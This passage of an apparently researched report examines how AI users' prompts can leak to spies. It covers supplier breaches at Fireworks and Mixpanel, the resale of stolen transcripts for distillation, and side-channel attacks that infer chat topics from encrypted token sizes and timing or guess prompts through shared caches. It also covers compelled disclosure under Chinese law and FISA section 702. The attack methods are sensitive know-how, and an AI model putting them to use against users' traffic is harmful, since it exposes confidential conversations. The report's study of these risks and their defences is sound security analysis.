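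Targeted collection would be especially hard to detect this way, because an intruder who copies only one ministry's requests would not copy prompts from Moore's test accounts. The ministry would have to plant tokens in its own prompts, and it would detect the theft only if the thief used one.

The results also apply only to the companies that Moore tested, so they are not evidence that any frontier company has or has not lost prompts. The three robbed companies were not a random sample, so the study can't be used to estimate what percentage of inference companies have thieves inside.

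### From Fireworks to Notion's customers

Fireworks, a Californian inference company with more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. It discovered the first on October 6. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed a well-known, financially motivated criminal group. The group took account and billing information and secrets that give access to other systems.

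The second breach began on October 23 at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day, the hackers went through that company to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there. They got internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks describes these hackers as criminals too.

Some of the data belonged to users of Notion, whose software many businesses use for notes and documents. Notion used Fireworks to run open models inside its product and to sort data for Insights, a feature that showed customers how they were using AI.

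Fireworks told Notion about the incident on November 2. Notion cut the connection and deleted all its data at Fireworks. Four days later, Fireworks told Notion that the hackers might have reached customer data, so they had probably copied the data before Notion deleted it. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the hackers accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces, the shared areas that its customers use. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer.

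Suppose an employee at a law firm had asked Notion's assistant to summarise a client's contract. The chat could have gone from the firm to Notion and then to Fireworks. The hackers may then have reached it through a cloud company that had no contract with either the firm or Notion. The datasets disappeared in the second break-in, so the transcripts probably did too, although Notion's notice does not settle this. A longer chain of companies also delays warnings. Notion learned that customer data might be involved 13 days after the hackers reached the development machines.

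The absence of customer names offers some protection, but not much if the chat itself reveals who the customer is. A contract summary may name both parties, and a model can sometimes identify a text's author from small clues.

OpenAI had lost a different kind of data a year earlier through Mixpanel, an analytics company that recorded how people used the website for OpenAI's API customers. Mixpanel discovered on November 9, 2025 that an attacker had copied part of its data, and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI told the public the next day, saying that the attacker had not broken into OpenAI's own systems or obtained prompts, answers, passwords, access keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

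| | Notion's data at Fireworks | OpenAI's data at Mixpanel |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's job | Running models and sorting data about AI use | Recording use of the API website |
| Text of conversations | Chat transcripts | None |
| Identifying details | Most transcripts could not be linked to a customer | Names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser types, user or organisation IDs |
| Likeliest use for a spy | Reading secrets in the text | Choosing whom to approach and writing a convincing email |

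The Mixpanel data would help an intelligence service identify people at a ministry or defence company who use OpenAI's API. A hacker could then send them a fake message about their account. OpenAI warned customers about such messages.

OpenAI's zero data retention setting would not have prevented this leak, because it does not cover account details and usage statistics. A customer using it could still have been named in the stolen dataset.

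### The trade in transcripts

Fireworks said its break-ins were part of a wider series of attacks that Google had described a week earlier. In these attacks, criminals steal access to AI models and sell it, while the real customer pays the bill. In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some organisations lost up to $1 million in total. Some groups now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling the access. The thieves mainly want the access keys, but prompts are often stored alongside them.

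Buyers of stolen access also expose their own prompts, which pass through the seller. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, as summarised in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Chinese AI developers pay for such conversations to use in distillation. This means training a model to imitate the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so these developers go through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards or access keys.

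Some of these services save their users' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts to AI companies. Anthropic also says that some Chinese AI companies sent their own users' requests to Claude, an American model, without the users' knowledge, and kept the exchanges for training.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot fully check its evidence. It counted 151 million exchanges in one campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba, but those operators were trying to collect Claude's written reasoning, so the figure does not show how many private customer conversations were passed to others.

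A developer that buys transcripts to get Claude's answers also gets the users' questions. Most of the people exposed are presumably users in China and others who wanted cheap or anonymous access. A foreign ministry with a direct contract would appear in these transcripts only if an employee or supplier had used a proxy service.

An intelligence service could buy such material, as an AI company does, or order it from the thieves. It could also steal the collection from whoever already has it. If the collection belongs to a Chinese AI company, the government could demand it under Chinese law.

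States have used criminals and private hackers in these ways before. In March 2025, US prosecutors said that i-Soon, a private Chinese hacking company, had sometimes broken into systems on its own initiative and sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 offices of China's state security and police ministries. It charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A service that pays that much for an inbox might well pay for a ministry's prompts.

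In 2017, US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, with directing and paying criminal hackers who stole data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. The officers wanted the mail of journalists, officials and company employees. One of the hackers also searched the accounts for credit card numbers. Evidence that thieves wanted money, as at Fireworks, therefore does not rule out that a state received a copy of the data.

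A state may also use what criminals have built. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that a Russian intelligence hacking group had used a criminal network of infected computers to reach devices connected with Ukraine's military. Microsoft could not tell whether the Russians had paid for access or taken it secretly.

The evidence does not link any state to the collection of AI prompts. The sellers Moore traced looked like individuals, investigators call the Fireworks hackers criminals, and the buyers in Anthropic's report are AI companies. The Feishu link shows that people in Beijing and Shanghai saw part of a test prompt, but it does not show that any of them worked for the government.

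In the closest documented example, data went the other way, from Chinese companies to an American one. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed conversations between their own models and their users into Claude so that they could train on Claude's responses. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information from individuals, large multinational companies and "state-affiliated actors". Anthropic does not say which state these actors were affiliated with.

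## Reading the subject of a conversation from encrypted traffic

An intelligence service may be able to learn something about a customer's conversations without breaking into an AI company or any of its suppliers. Anyone who can watch the customer's internet connection can see the timing and amount of encrypted data. Since 2024, several research teams have shown that this information can reveal the subject of a chat and, under favourable conditions, some of its wording. The teams tested this on traffic they had generated themselves. There is no public evidence that a state has done it to users of AI models.

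### Why streamed answers leak

A model writes its answer one token, or short piece of text, at a time. Most chat services send each piece as soon as it is ready so the user can start reading. TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, hides the text of each piece but adds only a fixed number of bytes to its size. The sizes of the pieces and the time between them therefore form a side channel, a by-product of the system that leaks information.

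*NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot, for example, sent each token in its own packet with 102 bytes of fixed material. DeepSeek's model splits the word "severability" into "sever" and "ability", so the word would travel as packets of 107 and 109 bytes. An eavesdropper who subtracts 102 from each learns that a five-letter piece came before a seven-letter one. Many other pairs of tokens would fit those lengths, but a long answer provides hundreds of these clues.

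The timing of encrypted traffic can also reveal information about a conversation, because of a common way to speed up models. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, as *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains. Predictable text passes the check more often and comes out faster. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr used these timing differences to tell medical conversations from coding ones on open-source systems, and more than 90 percent of their identifications were correct. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*.

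### Microsoft's test on 28 models

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) reports the broadest test on commercial services. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of one sensitive question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated Quora questions, each sent once, and added random spaces to the questions so that cached text would not distort the timing.

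For each answer, the researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the money laundering answers: a set of decision trees, a neural network designed for sequences, and a small language model adapted to take sizes and times as input instead of words. They trained the classifiers on 80 versions of the question and tested them on the other 20.

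A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the eavesdropper chooses the threshold for flagging it. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that concern the subject. Recall is the share of conversations on the subject that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarizes the classifier's performance in one number. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. Random guessing scores the share of test conversations that concern the subject, which was about half here.

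McDonald and Bar Or write that the best classifier exceeded 98 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Their detailed results show only 12 models above 98 percent and 17 above 97 percent, but by either count most of the services leaked a lot. Sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100 percent with sizes alone and 64 percent with timing alone. Google's Gemini models leaked less, with scores of 82 to 84 percent, and two of them sent about 55 tokens at a time. Amazon's Nova models scored 71 to 78 percent.

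The test was easier than real surveillance in one important way. All 100 versions ask nearly the same thing, so the models presumably gave similar answers, while few of the Quora questions were related to financial crime. The classifiers may have learned to recognise one typical answer rather than a subject. The results do not show that they could tell money laundering from tax evasion, or recognise a discussion of money laundering that began with an uploaded bank statement.

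McDonald and Bar Or think a real attacker could do better than they did, because longer conversations contain more clues and more training data helps. In a test on 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, their classifiers kept improving as the training set grew. But they concede that varied real traffic and network noise could make the attack less accurate.

### False alarms when the subject is rare

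About half of the test conversations concerned money laundering, but hardly any real ones do. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the money laundering conversations without flagging any ordinary ones. For eight of those models, the eavesdropper could find 50 percent and still flag no ordinary ones. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), a summary for the public, Microsoft says a government agency or internet provider could reliably identify users who ask about particular sensitive subjects. Microsoft adds that the amount and variety of the test data limit these projections.

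That limit is severe. A projected precision of 100 percent means that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test, so the strength of this evidence depends on how many ordinary questions the test included. McDonald and Bar Or do not state the number, but their results imply about 2,343, a fifth of the total. For several models, projected precision drops from 100 percent to 10.5 percent when the classifier has to find half of the conversations of interest. A single false alarm in 2,343 questions would be enough to cause this drop. It corresponds to 4.27 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against 0.5 correct finds, which gives a precision of 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5 percent.

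The true false-alarm rate can be above zero even if no false alarms occur in *n* tries. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *f* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore often use 3/*n* as an upper limit on the rate. If recall is *r*, precision in the projected traffic is *r* / (*r* + 10,000*f*).

| Ordinary questions with no false alarm | Highest rate that fits | False alarms per conversation of interest | Precision at 5% to 20% recall |
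|---|---|---|---|
| 2,343 (implied by the results) | 0.13% | 12.8 | 0.4% to 1.5% |
| 11,716 (all that were collected) | 0.026% | 2.6 | 2% to 7% |
| 150,000 (hypothetical) | 0.002% | 0.2 | 20% to 50% |

These are the worst cases that fit the data, and the true precision may be much higher. But the results are consistent both with an eavesdropper whose flags are always right and with one whose flags are wrong 98 times out of 100. Showing that at least half of the flags would be correct at 20 percent recall would require a test on about 150,000 ordinary questions with no false alarms.

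An imprecise classifier could still be useful as a first filter. At 1.5 percent precision, a flagged conversation is about 150 times as likely to be of interest as a random one. Watching the same person for longer helps even more. If the classifier flags 20 percent of the conversations of interest and 0.13 percent of the others, someone who has 20 conversations about the subject has a 93 percent chance of being flagged at least twice. The chance is about 1 in 3,000 for someone who has 20 unrelated conversations.

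This second figure assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they may not. A bank employee who asks about anti-fraud rules every day could repeatedly trigger the classifier.

### Recovering the text

NETECHO, a system built by Zhang and colleagues, tries to recover the conversation itself. The attacker first uses the same AI application as the victim and stores thousands of prompts and answers along with the traffic they produced. When the victim's traffic arrives, a classifier guesses the topic and finds the stored conversations with the most similar traffic. A language model then writes an answer in the style of those examples, choosing only words that fit the lengths the attacker observed. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, checks which one produces traffic most like the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times.

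Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,200 medical and legal conversations for $55 in model fees and about 150 hours of graphics processor time. They report success for 95 percent of the conversations, counting a recovered conversation as a success if it was at least 50 percent similar to the original. That threshold was very easy to meet in the medical tests because every prompt listed symptoms and asked the model to pick a disease. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the closest stored prompts scored 0.94 on average before recovery began, and the recovered ones scored 0.94 to 0.96.

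The legal tests are more informative because their prompts contained separate contract clauses. Similarity in meaning to the original prompts rose from 0.47 for the stored prompts to between 0.54 and 0.58 for the recovered ones. Results for the answers varied more. Their letter-by-letter similarity to the originals rose from 0.42 to 0.94 in the best case, where the attacker could run an identical copy of the victim's model. For GPT-4o, reached through its API, it rose only to 0.49, and the recovered answers were slightly further from the originals in meaning than the stored examples were.

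NETECHO therefore works best on routine text of a kind the attacker can collect in advance. A tariff offer is a poor target because its valuable parts differ from other offers. "15 percent" and "25 percent" have the same number of characters, so sizes alone would not show which figure the ministry had chosen. The model would produce a plausible figure, and a spy could mistake it for the real one.

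### Recognising the model and the kind of work

Traffic can also reveal which model a customer uses and roughly what they use it for. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models, using 60 prompts of six kinds, such as programming and mathematics. They also recorded 2,838 runs in which a team of AI agents worked on one of ten kinds of task. They published the traffic in September so that others could test attacks and defences on it.

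| What the eavesdropper guesses | Random guessing | Headline accuracy | Accuracy in the detailed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of ten models is answering | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of six kinds of prompt the user sent | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4%, from the answer's traffic alone |
| Which of ten kinds of task an agent team is doing | 10% | up to 90.7% | 85% to 86% |

Even the lower figures are far above chance, but the test conditions favoured the eavesdropper. The ten models were small, with about 3 to 15 billion parameters, and Pouryousef and colleagues ran them on their own server. A frontier company spreads its traffic over many machines and changes its software often, which could make the patterns less distinct. The classifier also chose every answer from a short list that contained the right one. Real traffic includes models and tasks outside any such list, and the accuracy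 figures do not show how often the classifier would assign those to the wrong category.

The agent results matter most for espionage, because agents exchange far more data with the model than people do. The strongest clue to the task was the size of the bursts of data that agents sent, which contain their working material. An eavesdropper who saw the traffic of only one agent could still identify the team's task 67 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the team was organised. But when a classifier trained on teams organised in one way was tested on teams organised in another, its accuracy fell from 83 percent to 52 percent.

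The fact that a defence company's agents are reviewing legal documents rather than writing software reveals little by itself, but it could help an intelligence service decide when to attempt a break-in or which office to target.

### Which states can watch the connection

The analysis requires few resources, so access to the connection is the main obstacle. The government of the country where the user is has the easiest access, since it can often order local internet providers to cooperate. A country that hosts a cable or exchange on the route may be able to do the same. In 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, The Guardian reported that GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was tapping fibre-optic cables and storing some of the traffic.

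Other states have to break into a telephone or internet company's network, as Salt Typhoon did in the United States, or get close enough to join the target's Wi-Fi network, for example in a hotel where a trade delegation is staying. On RAND's scale of attackers, a lone professional (OC2) could monitor the hotel Wi-Fi, but lasting access to a foreign country's main networks probably requires an OC4 intelligence service.

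The eavesdropper also needs a record of the size and time of individual pieces of the answer. Internet providers often keep only the total size and duration of each connection, which reveal little. In the September benchmark, the total size of the answer identified the model only 23 percent of the time. Recording the size and time of every piece takes only about three kilobytes for an answer of 500 pieces. A sample may be enough for some purposes. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) cites a study in which recording only a tenth of the traffic still gave results far above chance, although that study did not concern AI models.

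This method suits bulk collection better than targeted collection. An intelligence service already watching a trade ministry gains little by learning that its staff discuss tariffs. A government could gain far more by searching a whole country's traffic for people who ask about banned protests, which is the use that worries Microsoft most. The government would have to train its classifier on each model and subject, and retrain it when the AI company changes how it sends answers.

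Some of the people most at risk are harder to monitor this way. People in China who use Claude, for example, have to connect through a VPN or a proxy service. The local internet provider then sees traffic to the VPN, mixed with whatever else the user is doing. But the VPN can leave the sizes and timing of the traffic recognizable, and an intelligence service that can monitor traffic leaving the VPN may see the original pattern.

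### What the defences cost and leave open

AI companies can make it harder to infer a conversation's subject from encrypted traffic by padding each piece of an answer with text of random length, batching several tokens together, or injecting fake packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Main cost | Area under the curve, before and after | Adoption |
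|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Some extra data | 97.5% to 92.9% | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral |
| Batches of five tokens | The answer appears in jumps | 98.2% to 94.8% | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba batch to varying degrees |
| Injected packets | Two to three times as much traffic | 98.1% to 93.3% | No known adopter |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, although the attack still scores 93 percent with padding. The two are compatible because a small drop in the test score can mean many more false alarms when the subject is rare. Before Microsoft added padding, the attack on GPT-4o mini on its cloud scored 93.4 percent in the main test, yet projected precision was only 2.3 percent for an eavesdropper who wanted to find a tenth of the conversations of interest. According to the same study, better attacks could change this assessment.

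Microsoft's researchers began warning AI companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined, and several never replied. All the published Whisper Leak results predate these fixes, so they show how exposed users were in mid-2025, not today.

It is less clear how each OpenAI product is protected. Zhang and colleagues found that the web chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pad and batch their answers, and they did not attack those chatbots. In late 2025 they wrote that, to their knowledge, only Cloudflare claimed to pad its API responses. But Microsoft reports that OpenAI added random text to its streamed responses, and McDonald and Bar Or point to a change in OpenAI's software for API customers. The NETECHO results for GPT-4o may therefore not apply to current API traffic.

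A customer can also lose the protection by using an application built on a padded API. Suppose a law firm buys an assistant that runs on such a model. The AI company pads the answers it sends to the assistant's server, but the server removes the padding and sends the words on to the lawyer one at a time. An eavesdropper near the law firm sees this second, unprotected stream. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot like this on GPT-4o and correctly identified which of ten topics a legal conversation was about 89 percent of the time. When they attacked the API directly, they were right 81 percent of the time.

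In simulations, fake packets helped only in large numbers. With one fake packet for every five real ones, the attack's accuracy barely changed in four of six tests. With one for every real packet, it dropped to between 12 and 39 percent in all six, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

An eavesdropper can also train a new classifier on the protected traffic. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* cites a re-evaluation of nine defences for other kinds of internet traffic, most of which failed once attackers adapted to them. Sending answers in equal-sized pieces at a constant rate protects them much better, but it wastes bandwidth and slows them down.

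A customer that does not need to see the answer appear word by word can turn streaming off. The eavesdropper then sees little more than the total size and how long the answer took. The delay hardly matters for a program that processes documents overnight, but it makes a chat feel slow.

### When the eavesdropper is another customer

Some timing attacks need no access to the victim's connection. With caching, an answer starts sooner if the company has recently processed a prompt with the same beginning. If a company shares its cache between customers, one customer can find out what another has sent by submitting guesses and timing the answers.

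Suppose a ministry's prompts start with a standard template that the attacker knows, followed by "Our opening offer is 15 percent". The attacker sends the template with 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent in turn and measures how quickly each answer starts. The figure whose answer starts soonest is probably the one the ministry used. Unlike an analysis of packet sizes, this method can distinguish 15 percent from 25 percent. However, the cache helps only if the two prompts match from the first word. An attacker who does not know what comes before the secret must guess that too before the company clears the cache.

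Giving each customer a separate cache stops the attack. Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that this raised the typical wait for the first word by about 45 percent on a model with 14 billion parameters, because customers could no longer share cached work when their prompts began the same way. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and counts how many different continuations customers try after the same sensitive beginning. After too many, it delays the answers so that they appear uncached. This reduced three known attacks to little better than guessing.

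The first few guesses still get through, so a secret with few likely values, such as a round tariff rate, might remain exposed. The attacker needs only an ordinary account and some patience, so an OC2 professional could carry out the attack wherever customers share a cache. Yan and Zhang tested open models on a server they controlled, so their results do not show whether any frontier AI company is vulnerable.

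## Disclosure compelled by law: DeepSeek and the US providers

A government that can order an AI company to hand over customers' data may not need to hack the company or bribe its staff, and it can often forbid the company to tell the customers. China and the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, both have laws that allow this. How much a foreign customer could lose depends on what data the company still holds and whether anyone can refuse the order.

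### Where DeepSeek's prompts went

DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025, stores its users' data in China. Its privacy policy that year covered prompts, uploaded files, chat histories and device details. DeepSeek set no fixed limit on how long it kept them and reserved the right to share them with the authorities where the law required it.

South Korea's privacy regulator examined the service soon after its launch there. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the text of prompts as well as device and network details.

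DeepSeek replied that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance and that DeepSeek had sent the data to improve security and the user interface. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the regulator saw no need to send whole prompts for those purposes. DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10, 2025. China's foreign ministry said the government had never asked companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, which leaves open what it may ask for legally.

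The regulator did not find that the Chinese state had received anything. But the transfers gave a second Chinese company copies of the prompts, so the state could request them from either company.

Other governments acted on similar worries in 2025.

| Government | Restriction | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January | The privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek claimed that EU law did not apply to it |
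| Taiwan, January | Ban in government agencies | Data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia, February | Removal from government devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| Berlin, June | The city's privacy regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | Chinese authorities' wide rights of access to data |
| Czech Republic, July | Ban in public administration | Storage in China and the company's duty to cooperate with the state |

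These decisions rested mainly on where the data was and which laws applied to it. An unnamed senior US official made the most direct accusation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information and statistics with China's surveillance apparatus. The official gave no evidence that outsiders could check.

The restrictions mostly concern DeepSeek's own app and website. Anyone can download its models and run them elsewhere, so that DeepSeek doesn't receive the prompts. A customer who buys access from another seller still needs to check that the seller runs the model itself, as the case of the Chinese AI company in Moore's canary token tests showed.

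DeepSeek also left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it took them only minutes. The database held chat histories, access keys and details of internal systems, and anyone who found it could take full control of it. Its logs went back to January 6, according to CyberInsider, so a thief who found it when Wiz did could have read about three weeks of them.

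DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Nobody has shown that another outsider found it before Wiz did. An amateur (OC1 on RAND's scale) could have copied the chats, as could any intelligence service that scanned the same addresses. A user worried only about the Chinese government would have underestimated how many others could read the chats.

### Two readings of China's National Intelligence Law

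Many of the warnings about Chinese AI companies cite two articles of a 2017 Chinese law. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", and to keep any secrets they learn about this work. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to request such help.

On the broader reading, the two articles create a general duty to hand over data, so if an officer asks DeepSeek for an account's chats, the company must provide them and may not tell the user. Neither article exempts foreigners' data or limits requests to named suspects. Another article allows the authorities to detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work. Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on Chinese security policy, drew attention to these obligations soon after the law passed.

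Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, considers the text much vaguer than this. Phrases about supporting and cooperating with officials are common in Chinese laws. The two articles do not mention data or set out a procedure for demanding it. The words "in accordance with law" suggest that an agency needs some further legal basis, and Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect the lawful rights of people and organisations. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, relied on a similarly narrow reading in 2018 to argue that Chinese law did not oblige it to put back doors in its equipment.

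Donald Clarke, an American professor of Chinese law, objected that the Huawei opinion dealt with the wrong problem. In his view, the important question is whether a company could refuse the government, and Chinese courts do not act as an independent check on the Communist Party or the security services. A company that thought a request unlawful would therefore have no effective way to challenge it.

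The narrow reading of the text therefore gives a foreign customer little reassurance, though it does change what to expect. Officials might use the law routinely if it were a working system for collecting data. But if its force comes from political power, much depends on how badly an agency wants the data and how well connected the company is, and repealing Article 7 would change little.

Other Chinese laws provide a firmer basis for demanding chat logs. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security officers collect data to protect national security or investigate crime. Officers must first go through "strict" approval procedures, but the law does not require court approval.

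A trade ministry should assume that the Chinese state can obtain prompts stored at DeepSeek. How often it has done so is unknown.

### What US agencies can collect under section 702

US law sets out a more detailed procedure for intelligence agencies, but it too gives foreign customers limited protection. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets agencies target foreigners outside the United States and collect their communications with the help of US companies. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains how Section 702 works.

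Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their rules for choosing targets and handling data to a special court that meets in secret. The court approves the rules for up to a year but does not approve each target. The agencies then choose people by identifiers such as email addresses and send directives to companies, which must help. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

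Suppose the official with the tariff offer works in Europe and registered an AI account with a government email address. A US agency would not need to suspect the official of a crime. FISA's definition of foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of US foreign affairs, and another country's negotiating position seems to fit. The agency could add the address to its list and direct the AI company to supply the chats, without telling the official.

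The law covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, which seems to include an AI service that holds customers' chats. No published ruling appears to settle this, but OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge in their transparency reports that the government can use FISA to request content. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 listed Google and Microsoft among the companies already supplying data under section 702. It is not publicly known whether agencies have used section 702 to obtain chats with Google's Gemini.

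Congress widened the range of companies the law covers in April 2024. Two years earlier, the court had sided with a company that objected to taking part. The ruling is heavily redacted, but sources cited by NCJA, an association of criminal justice officials, say it concerned a data centre service. The judges reportedly held that the service fell outside the law because it did not itself let users send or receive messages.

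The new wording adds any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. Congress exempted homes, hotels and similar accommodation, community facilities and restaurants. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute critical of the change, argues that almost every other American business fits the definition. It quotes Marc Zwillinger, a lawyer who advised the court in the 2022 case and thought the wording far broader than its stated purpose required.

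The Senate Intelligence Committee described a much smaller change in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024). The committee intended the wording to cover only the type of service in the court case, and said the number of companies involved was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised Congress a list, but the list is classified. The committee's statement does not change the text of the law, and in 2026 a bill to narrow the definition was still before Congress.

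For AI customers, the change probably matters most in how it affects their vendor's suppliers. The vendor may well have been covered already, but a data centre that rents it machines might not have been. If an agency could get readable data from the data centre, it would not need to approach the vendor. The vendor might never learn of the directive, and its transparency report would not include it.

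### A law that expired while the collection went on

Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then by another 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, but could not agree on a longer renewal. The authority ended on June 12.

Collection did not end with it. Members of Congress and their aides say the court approved another year of surveillance in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The government had not published that order as of early December. Existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire, and the court can still hold a company in contempt for disobeying one. Collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

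An AI company could argue in court that a directive issued under a repealed law no longer binds it, but a similar argument failed in 2008. The court ruled that a directive to Yahoo still applied even though the surveillance law it was issued under had expired. Yahoo's identity was revealed later, in declassified papers.

If Congress does not renew section 702, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect many foreign engineers and business people. It might protect the trade official less, because FISA counts a foreign government and its parts as foreign powers.

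The government badly wants the authority back. It says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). Much of the argument in Congress is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That reform would not help foreign customers, since agencies could still search for their communications without a warrant.

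### Identity requests and data held abroad

National security letters are narrower and cannot be used to obtain the text of a conversation. OpenAI and Anthropic describe them as requests for limited information about a user's identity. The FBI can send one without a judge's approval and usually forbids the company to disclose it.

A name can still be valuable. The FBI might know that an anonymous account asked about a military system and use a national security letter to find out who pays for the account. If that person were a foreigner abroad, an intelligence agency could then seek the chats under section 702. Zero data retention would not prevent the FBI from getting the name, because it does not cover account records.

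The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are. Microsoft had refused to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court had agreed with it. Congress passed the Act while the case was before the Supreme Court.

The Act is mainly a law about criminal investigations, though European critics sometimes describe it as a general licence for American spying. US police still normally need a warrant to get the text of private chats. They could seek one for someone suspected of espionage or breaking sanctions, but a trade official doing an ordinary job would have more reason to worry about section 702.

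The Act also lets the United States make agreements that allow foreign authorities to send data orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements. Authorities elsewhere often have to go through slower legal assistance treaties, although OpenAI (2026) says it may answer some foreign orders directly where US law and its own policies allow.

### What the companies report

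OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. The ordinary ones come mostly from police and prosecutors, and they are growing quickly at OpenAI.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Requests for account data | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
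| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

OpenAI's newest figures come from its *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic provided data for both of its content requests and for seven of the 20 others. In late July 2026, that was still the latest period on Anthropic's transparency page.

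Neither company includes national security requests in these counts, because the US government allows companies to publish them only in ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported 0 to 249 requests, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. Anthropic uses a different reporting option, with narrower ranges and a one-year delay. For all of 2024, it reported 0 to 99 requests, targeting 0 to 99 accounts.

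These ranges do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has ever received a FISA directive, but the upper limits are evidence against bulk collection from either company through these legal orders in the periods covered. Even if OpenAI had received orders for 249 accounts, each belonging to a different section 702 target, those accounts would represent only 0.07 percent of the year's estimated targets.

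The ranges would not include data that an agency intercepted on a cable or obtained through a directive to a cloud provider or another subcontractor. They are also a poor guide to 2026, when both companies had more customers. No comparable figures are known for Chinese authorities' requests to DeepSeek.

### How a copyright case stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

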